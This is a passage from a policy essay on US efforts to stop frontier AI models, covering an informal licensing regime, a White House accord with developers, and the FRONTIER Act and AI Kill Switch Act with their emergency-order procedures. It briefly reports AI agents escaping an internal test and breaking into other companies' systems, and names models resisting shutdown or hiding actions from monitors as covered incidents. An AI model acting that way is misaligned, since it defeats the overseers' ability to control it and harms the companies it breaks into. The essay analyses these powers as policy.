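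Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. Conner concedes that no single step creates one, but he thinks the steps together do, because officials set the standard, influence who gets early access and decide when the public may have the model. Companies cooperate because of the threat in the June directive.

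Conner worries about how a president could use such control. The administration could give the Republican Party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and leave out the Democrats. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but the framework's secrecy would make either hard to detect.

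The White House denies that it is licensing anything. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", in a statement to the New York Times quoted by IAPP. Her description is supported by the facts that a company can decline the review without breaking the law and that OpenAI waited only 13 days. The June directive is also poor evidence that officials punish companies for refusing a review, because Anthropic had let government agencies test Fable before it launched.

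But a company gains little by taking part. A business with a licence can normally expect to keep selling its product unless something changes. Anthropic went through the government's tests but lost permission to serve foreigners three days after the launch. Officials can also extend an informal review for as long as they like, without giving reasons that a court could examine.

The system therefore works like licensing for any company that believes a refusal would bring an export order. Most American developers probably believe this after what happened in June and what Kessler told Congress about his bureau's "tools". They bear much of the burden of a licence without a deadline, written reasons or an appeal.

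### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed what the White House called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. Each company promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

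The accord gives the government no power to stop a model. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies had already taken or promised some of its steps. An outside auditor could still make warnings more reliable, because officials would no longer rely only on the developer's account. That depends on whether the auditor is independent and whether officials see the full reports.

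Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much after AI models had broken into other companies' systems. Self-policing does not protect anyone from a developer that decides to release a model despite safety concerns, although OpenAI showed some restraint the day before the signing by halting the rollout of a new model over such concerns.

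The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that it will also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Any power for the task force to ban models would have to come from Congress.

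### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked on together. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

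A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping someone make or release a weapon, including a cyber weapon; by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping control.

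The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which is looser than "imminent" suggests. A risk can be present for years before anything happens, so on a literal reading the Secretary would have to show that the risk exists now, not that an attack is about to occur. A court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require more, but the sponsors could settle the question by rewriting one line.

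The definition would also have mattered to Anthropic's defence of Fable, which was that other public models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do. The bill counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But its explicit exception for public information covers only sources "other than a foundation model" (a broad, general-purpose model), so the government could reply that GPT-5.5's answers do not count as public information. If that reply succeeded, a dangerous ability could still be grounds for an order against one developer even if every rival's model had it.

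The Secretary could use the power in two stages. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. Before issuing one, he must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why the danger is too urgent for that. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and main reasons. It lasts 90 days, and he can renew it any number of times if he makes a new finding each time.

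Each order must state the criteria for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. Congress must receive a copy of the order within three days. The Secretary can also limit an order to particular users, purposes or safeguards. The power covers models that a company uses only internally, so the Secretary could act against one that the company's own staff cannot control. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately breaks one could face up to ten years in prison.

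The sponsors also tried to prevent another directive like the one in June. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's stated reason for the June directive was that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason, send an export letter and say that section 8 did not apply. The developer would then have to persuade a judge that the real reason was catastrophic risk.

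### A warning and no test

Suppose a developer reports to the Commerce Department in February that its new model, without safeguards, can write software that shuts down power stations. The developer plans to release the model in March with safeguards it believes will work. The department has no test for this ability and has never examined the safeguards.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order on this evidence. He would not need a technical assessment, and the developer, which knows the model best, has told him that it can do enormous damage. He would have trouble justifying an order without notice, because the model is not yet on sale and the developer came forward voluntarily. So he first asks the developer to fix the problem. It offers to postpone the release by two weeks, which he considers inadequate, and he serves the order on 1 March.

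| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 March | The order takes effect |
| 11 March | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 10 April | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer waited until 11 March |
| 15 April | The provisional order ends unless he has issued a final one |
| 14 July | A final order issued on 15 April ends unless he renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must share everything he relied on, which in this case is the developer's own report. He must also show that the order is supported by "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define. The developer would argue that its warning was about the model without safeguards, a version nobody plans to release. The Secretary would answer that he has no reason to trust untested safeguards when a failure could black out a city. He can appoint the official who hears the case, so the order would probably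 stand.

A final order would be harder to defend. By then the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could cancel an arbitrary order. A judge would expect the Secretary to explain why the safeguards were not enough, and the Secretary could not base that explanation on a report that describes only the model without safeguards. The government could therefore use the warning alone to stop the model for about six weeks, but probably not for several months.

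Six weeks would be long enough to run an existing test. But building one can take months, as it did with the UK institute's Zero Energy network, so a department that started from nothing in March might still have no results in mid-April.

The bill gives the Secretary a reason not to publish testing methods. Before making the finding for a final order, he must apply any methods he has published that are relevant to the danger, but if he has published none, he need not carry out a technical assessment. A Secretary who wanted to act quickly on a developer's statements could therefore do so more easily if he had published no methods for checking them.

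The bill would partly make up for this at the largest companies. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verifier. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would then have a second opinion from people with access to the developer's full records.

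The bill would bar courts from reviewing most challenges to a provisional order until a final order replaced it. It makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. That exception does not clearly cover a developer that accepts the law as constitutional but accuses the Secretary of using it to punish criticism. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court said that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court, so a judge might hear the case anyway. Otherwise, an 18-day ban like the one in June could begin and end without any court examining the Secretary's motive.

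### Acting only after an incident

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Large AI companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut their models down, and the Secretary could order them to use it only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred.

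Such incidents include a model that resists shutdown, hides its actions from its monitors or pursues a goal that nobody intended. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A developer's warning is not an incident, so the report about power stations would give the Secretary no authority to act. Amazon's report on Fable wouldn't either, because the model had obeyed its users and nobody was harmed.

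The bill is therefore useful mainly against a model that its developer is losing control of, and much less useful against criminals using a model that follows their instructions. It may also fail to cover some losses of control, because it excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". For example, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of the test, and the government could answer that the test ended when the agents escaped.

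Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days, and that report could lead to a shutdown. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and he would have five days to answer. If he did not answer, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill sets no expiration date for orders. A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

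Supporters say this would not slow the industry down. In *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies able to shut down their agents will win customers that their competitors cannot. That is a good argument for having a shutdown switch, but it does not settle who should be able to order a company to use it.

### The powers side by side

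| | EU AI Act | Italy's data-protection orders | FRONTIER Act (bill) | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Breach of the act, or systemic risk | Suspected misuse of personal data | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has happened |
| Proof | Measure must be "necessary and appropriate" | Provisional view of the facts in urgent cases | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Determination that the incident occurred |
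| Who decides | European Commission | Data-protection authority | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Notice | Usually ten working days | None in urgent cases | Yes, unless there is no time | None required |
| Scope | The EU market | Data of people in Italy | Development, release or internal use | Proportionate steps up to shutdown |
| Duration | No fixed limit | Until the authority lifts it | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No fixed limit |
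| Appeal | EU courts | Italian courts | Hearing first, court after a final order | Petition to the Secretary, or appeals court |
| Developer's warning | Can prompt an evaluation | Irrelevant unless it concerns data | Can support a provisional order | Not enough |

The June directive had weaker safeguards than most of these. Lutnick set no end date and no public conditions for lifting it, and the law exempted it from most court review. The FRONTIER Act would improve on all three points, though court review would come late. The Kill Switch Act allows a quicker appeal, but a company that lost its appeal could stay shut down indefinitely.

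None of the four laws requires officials to test a model before they first stop it. The EU's law comes closest, because the Commission can demand access to a model, and a developer could tell a court that officials had not used this power.

### Where the American bills stand

In early September, a third proposal looked more promising than either House bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill that they hoped to introduce within days. The draft would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would also override state AI laws.

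The negotiators soon disagreed over how far to go. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to advance a separate AI safety bill, but a Republican objection blocked it. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep trying.

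The elections did not advance any of these proposals. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would then have to reintroduce their bills and find new votes. They would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump in September as still opposed to regulation.

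The July text of the FRONTIER Act would permanently replace state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, including those in California and New York. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended state AI rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A legislator who supports the emergency power might still vote against the bill to protect state laws.

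### Too much power, or too little?

Trump made the simplest case against any such power on the day he signed the accord. Rugaber and colleagues reported that he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and described it as a race with China that has no second place. Conner worries about favouritism and concludes that Congress should limit the power to stop models. A stronger objection than Trump's is that the same worry could equally justify giving no official that power. Under section 8, the Commerce Secretary must consult his department's senior AI official but may ignore the advice.

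Someone who wants the government never to stop a model would have to persuade Congress to pass a law that forbids stopping one. If Congress does nothing, the Commerce Department can still use its export letters.

Others think emergency orders come too late. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Some critics want developers to get approval before release, as drug companies do. The burden of proof would then fall on the company, which has the model and the money to test it.

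The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme before release, but would not require the systems to pass. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing for a vote on an AI bill of theirs (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

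The Ban Superintelligence Act, as its title indicates, would prohibit a whole class of AI. Officials would have to decide which systems belong to that class. They might rely heavily on a developer's own description, though companies could avoid the word "superintelligence" in their marketing. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the Act would need a much narrower definition than his.

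Requiring approval before release delays every model, including the harmless ones. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year, one of which deserves a ban, and each waits 30 days for approval. The 19 acceptable models are delayed by a combined 570 days. If each day of delay costs customers $2 million, the total is $1.14 billion a year. An emergency power avoids that cost but leaves the dangerous model on sale until officials notice the danger. If they take 30 days, approval is worthwhile only if the model would cause more than $1.14 billion in expected damage during that time. Officials could reduce the delay by testing a model while its developer is still finishing it.

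Approval would matter most for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released. Section 8 would let the Secretary forbid a developer from publishing a model's weights, but he would have to learn of the danger before release. The FRONTIER Act allows a developer to publish its risk assessment "concurrently with" the model, so he might not see the warning until the day the weights are available to download.
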